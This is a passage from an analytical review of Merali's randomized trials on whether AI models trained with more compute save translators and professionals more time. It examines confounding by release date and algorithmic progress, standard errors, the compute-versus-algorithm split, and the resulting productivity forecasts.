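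The slow group saved about four times as many seconds as the fast group, but only about one and a half times as much in percentage terms. Much of the gap in seconds arises because slow translators took longer to begin with. If both groups had saved the same percentage, the slow group would still have saved 2.6 times as many seconds.

Seconds are the right unit for an agency that wants to know where a better model would free up the most time, but percentages matter more for wage inequality, which is Merali's interest. A translator who is paid a fixed price per text and cuts the time by 10% earns 11% more per hour, whether the text used to take four minutes or ten. If faster translators cut their time by 10% and slower ones by 15%, their hourly earnings would rise by about 11% and 18%. Slower translators would still catch up somewhat, but much less than the fourfold difference in seconds saved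 suggests.

Even the smaller gap is uncertain. The fast group's slope has a standard error of 20.4 seconds, about as large as the slope itself, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. As a share of that group's average time, the data are consistent with anything from a 26% saving to an 8% increase. For the slow group, the range is roughly an 8% to 22% saving. The trial is therefore good evidence that larger models helped slow translators, but not that they helped fast translators proportionally less. A regression of log time with separate slopes for the two groups would test this directly, but Merali does not report one.

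Speed is also an odd measure of a translator's skill. A translator who rushed through the baseline text and produced mediocre work that met the minimum standard counts as high-skilled, while a meticulous one who took fifteen minutes probably counts as low-skilled. Merali first says he could rank people by their earnings per minute on the baseline task, which would have given some weight to quality, but then he splits them by time alone.

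Noy and Zhang measured skill by the grade on the first task. In their trial, ChatGPT saved time for people with both low and high first grades. It also narrowed the gap in quality, because the low scorers improved their grades while the high scorers kept theirs. Merali reports no separate grade or earnings slopes for his two groups, so it is unknown whether translators who did poor work without AI gained the most from a larger model.

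## What random assignment can and cannot show about compute

Merali assigned models to translators at random, but he could not assign compute on its own. Each model also came with its developer's choice of training data and methods, and with a release date. If translators with Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished sooner than translators with a small model, random assignment is a good reason to credit the model, because the two groups should otherwise have differed only by chance. Crediting the model's compute also requires assuming that nothing else that matters to a translator rose or fell along with compute across the thirteen models. Random assignment does not support that assumption, so on the question of compute, the trial is closer to an observational study with thirteen cases.

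### What else differs between large and small models

Release date is probably the biggest problem. Developers use more compute each year, but they also find better methods and data (algorithmic progress). If the larger models in the translation trial were also newer, some of their advantage came from those improvements. Merali estimates that training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period his professionals trial covers. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 15 months (this reference's own calculation), so the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in compute could include 15 months of other improvements. If instead the small models were recent and some of the large ones were old, the estimate would understate the effect of compute. Nobody outside the project can tell which error applies without a list of the models.

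A model trained mostly on English text may write poor Hindi or Arabic even with a lot of training compute. If the developers of the larger models also collected more text in those languages, the slope would combine the effects of compute and language coverage. Separate slopes for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic would help distinguish them, since a benefit in Hindi and Arabic but not in Spanish would point toward language coverage. Merali registered an analysis of this kind but has not reported it.

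Developers also train models on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. This can take little compute and still make a large difference to a translator. A badly tuned model may summarize the text instead of translating it, or add comments that the translator has to delete.

Some small models also learn from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Their own training compute then understates the total compute used to produce them, which would make the compute slope too flat. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* explains that training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities when the initial training on text took 90–99% of it. Distillation, artificial training data and later training in reasoning have since weakened the link. This affects the 2025 professionals trial more than the 2024 translation trial,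 which used older models.

The compute figures may also be wrong, because developers of closed models usually keep them secret. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He gave a figure only for 2026 models, most of which took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may still be right.

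If every compute figure in the trial were too high by the same factor, the slope would not change, because it depends only on the ratios between models. If only the largest models' compute were overestimated, and the true range were fiftyfold instead of a hundredfold, the same total time saving would come from less extra compute, and the slope would rise from 51 seconds to about 60 (this reference's own calculation). Random errors in the figures would also tend to flatten the slope. The most likely errors in compute would therefore make the effect look too small, unlike a link between compute and release date.

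### Thirteen models and 1,392 tasks

Merali reports ordinary standard errors, which treat the 1,392 tasks as independent, and does not mention clustering. Clustered standard errors would allow for correlation between results from the same translator. Clustering would matter a lot if each translator had used one model throughout. It matters less if Merali randomly assigned a model separately for each text, as the number of control tasks suggests, because a slow translator's times would then be spread across several models.

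Repeating the random assignment would not make up for the small number of models. Each model accounts for about 107 tasks, and its peculiarities affect all of them. If one model happens to be unusually good at Hindi, hiring more translators will not average that away. The experiment can still compare these thirteen models, but a claim about compute in general rests on thirteen observations.

The size of the problem depends on how much models with equal compute differ. The variance of the slope grows by a factor of roughly

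1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per model and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from the model itself, and not from the translator or the text. Suppose models with equal compute typically differ by 25 seconds per text. The standard error of the time slope then rises from 15.7 seconds to about 17.7, and the slope is still statistically significant. If they differ by 50 seconds, about as much as a tenfold change in compute, the standard error is about 22.7 seconds and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 second saved to 101. Earnings per minute are more fragile, because a ρ of just 1% would make that slope insignificant. The grade slope holds up much better. Even if models with equal compute differed by 0.2 points, it would be more than three times its standard error. (These figures are this reference's own calculations.)

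Merali could settle this by averaging the results for each model and fitting a line through the thirteen averages. Clustering standard errors by model is more common, but the standard formula is unreliable with so few clusters.

### The professionals trial

In the 2025 professionals trial, Merali added model release date as a measure of progress. He recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They needed at least a year of experience and a salary above $40,000, and he screened out about 90% of applicants with a survey. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of thirteen models on a text-only chat website. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analyzing a business experiment, evaluating vendor contracts and making slides.

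The trial differed somewhat from the one Merali had registered. He had planned to test sixteen models with 250 people in five professions, including solicitors and software engineers, and to give each person three tasks. The published regressions contain at most 479 tasks, or about one per person, so he could not compare the same person's work across different models. He had also planned to finish the fieldwork by 31 July 2025, but he used GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. If he added GPT-5 late, its users may have differed from the other participants.

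| Outcome | Measured against | Observations | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Year of model progress | 473 | −8% | 0.04 |
| Time | Tenfold compute | 316 | −6% | 0.31 |
| Grade, AI alone | Tenfold compute | 109 | +0.51 points | below 0.01 |
| Grade, people using AI | Tenfold compute | 167 | −0.03 points | 0.85 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 6% saving runs from a 16% saving to a 6% increase (this reference's own calculation). The translators' 9% is well within that range, so the result neither supports nor contradicts the translation trial.

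The grades cover only analytical tasks, which people could complete without other software. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7 on their own, but people using AI averaged about 4.3 whether their model was large or small. Merali concludes that people improved the output of weak models and made the output of strong ones worse.

In the translation trial, by contrast, a tenfold increase in compute raised grades by 0.25 points. The two results may not conflict, because the 95% interval for the professionals, −0.33 to +0.27 points, includes 0.25. But the data do show that people gained less from extra compute than models working alone did (p about 0.01, again this reference's own calculation).

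The kind of work may explain some of the difference. A model gives a translator a full draft of the final text, and the translator can leave good sentences alone. A consultant has to decide what to ask for and how to fit the answer into a report, so more of the result depends on the consultant. Merali did not grade unedited AI translations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the translators improved or worsened them.

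### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. In his yearly regression, the logarithm of time falls by 0.083 a year. He multiplies the compute slope, 0.0608, by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth in compute, which gives 0.048, and credits the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress. These figures give a split of 58% to 42%, which he reports elsewhere in the paper. The 56% seems to come from a version of the yearly regression with fewer controls.

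The subtraction would work only if the compute slope measured the effect of compute alone. But the compute regression doesn't control for release date, so its slope also includes the effect of algorithmic progress whenever larger models are newer. If compute had grown exactly sixfold every year, a model's compute would determine its release date, and both regressions, run on the same people, would produce the same line. The estimated share of progress due to compute would then be 100%, even if better algorithms had caused all the progress.

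Merali also ran the compute and yearly regressions on different groups of people. The compute regression covers only AI users, while the yearly one adds the control group, whose members he treats as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The yearly regression has 157 more observations, which fits a control group of about 160, this report's own estimate from the standard errors in his other tables. About a third of the yearly sample therefore had no AI but is counted at month zero, so a benefit from having AI at all can look like progress from one model to the next.

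On analytical tasks, the regression that includes the control group shows grades rising by 0.38 points per year of model progress, a highly significant trend. Among AI users alone, grades did not rise with compute, and Merali describes quality as flat across model generations. The yearly rise therefore probably comes mostly from the difference between using AI and not using it. The same may be true of the 8% yearly time saving.

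Even without these problems, the compute slope is too uncertain to show how much of the yearly saving came from compute. Its 95% interval contains values that would put compute's share below zero or above 100%. Merali acknowledges "some uncertainty in the exact split". He also says he will put release date and compute into the same regression, which is the natural test, but none of the thirty tables in his appendix includes that regression.

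Other estimates give algorithms a larger role. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to them, and IT之家 reported that McCandlish credited them with many of the recent gains. Both estimates concern what models can do, not how much time they save people, so neither can replace Merali's 44%. But if algorithms matter that much, release date could also account for a good part of the compute slope in the translation trial.

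### Comparing three sizes of Llama

A cleaner test would use models from one developer that differ as little as possible except in size. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*. They randomly gave 112 people an assistant based on one of three Llama models from Meta, with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The participants did not know which model they had. They answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual and earned bonuses for correct answers. For each question, the assistant retrieved relevant passages from the manual and passed them to the model. Participants could also search the manual themselves.

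People with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models answered more accurately than people with the smallest one. The 70-billion model was not significantly better than the 8-billion model (p = 0.35), and the time people took did not differ significantly either (p = 0.075). With only 37 or 38 people per model, a modest benefit from the largest could easily have gone undetected. At every size, people working with the assistant scored higher than the assistant did when given the original question once, whereas people using Merali's strongest models scored lower than those models did alone.

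The three models had the same training-data cut-off, December 2023, but they came from different Llama versions (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so their training methods may still have differed. Compute also depends on the amount of training text, not just on model size. Froma and colleagues adjusted their analysis of accuracy for differences between people and between questions, and the analysis of Merali's translation data needs the same adjustment.

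In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model to explain why larger AI models might not improve joint work. A worker has limited time and chooses how much effort to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger one lets them spend less effort on each project and complete more projects. A worker who overestimates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range a larger AI can then reduce total output. A worker who underestimates it spends too long on each project, so output still rises with a larger AI, but more slowly. Underestimation might explain why some professionals reworked drafts that were already good, but Merali did not report what participants believed about their models, so this can't be tested with his data.

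### From short texts to the American economy

Merali uses the translation trial to estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 6.9% over ten years. He adapts a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by the average productivity gain on those tasks and by labor's share of costs:

19.9% × 61.2% × 57% ≈ 6.9%.

Merali uses the translation trial to calculate the 61.2%. Acemoglu had used 27%, the average of a 14% gain among call-center workers and the 40% gain that Noy and Zhang found. Merali estimates that the call-center workers' model took about 10²³ operations to train and Noy and Zhang's about 10²⁴. He then scales both gains up to a model trained with 10³⁰ operations, using the relationship between compute and time in the trial.

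Merali's extrapolation assumes that the trend continues far beyond the two orders of magnitude he tested, and that compute helps other workers in the same proportion as translators. For example, if a small model gives translators half the benefit of a large one, it should also do so in call centers and offices, even if the benefit is bigger or smaller there. The professionals trial gives little support for this second assumption, since the estimated effect of compute on time was not statistically significant and its estimated effect on grades was close to zero.

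Merali's 6.9% is about ten times Acemoglu's figure mainly because of an assumption about profitability, rather than because of more compute. Acemoglu assumed that only 23% of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years, while Merali assumes that all of them will be. Merali points out that the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which needs cameras and other expensive equipment, while the AI for the whole translation trial cost less than a dollar to run. That is a good reason to raise the 23%, but companies also have to pay for setting up AI systems and checking their work. With Acemoglu's 23%, Merali's estimate would be 1.6% (this reference's own calculation).

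Merali took the figure of 10³⁰ operations from an Epoch AI forecast for 2030. Most Claude models in 2026 were trained with about 10²⁶ operations or fewer. If leading models are near that level, compute would have to grow about tenfold every year to reach 10³⁰ by 2030. Better algorithms could deliver the same gains with less compute, but the slope of productivity against compute cannot be used to predict when.

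Merali responds to doubts about the forecast by arguing that it is conservative. Translators are among the workers most exposed to AI, so he expects that small models have already given them an unusually large share of the possible gains, and that larger models have more room to help in other jobs. He also leaves out any speed-up in scientific research. These are reasonable arguments for a higher forecast, but they do not make the trend any more likely to continue to 10³⁰.

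In the paper on the professionals trial, Merali raises the estimate to about 20%. He starts from the 81.3% increase in earnings per minute among people with AI and assumes that task times fall by a further 8% a year. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, this gives a gain of 175.1% on exposed tasks. Multiplying that gain by 19.9% and by 57% gives 19.9%.

Both inputs to the final estimate, the 81.3% and the 8%, are doubtful. The 81.3% is a task-by-task average of earnings per minute. Starting from average time instead would reduce the final estimate to about 7% (this reference's own calculation). The yearly regression includes the control group, so some of the benefit of having AI at all may be counted in both figures.

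Merali has since planned ECONbench, a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who would do standardized tasks whenever a developer releases a major model. He does not appear to have published any ECONbench results by early December 2026. The panel could replace the assumed 8% with a measured yearly trend, but separating the effects of compute and algorithms would still require reliable compute figures and models of similar age but different sizes.
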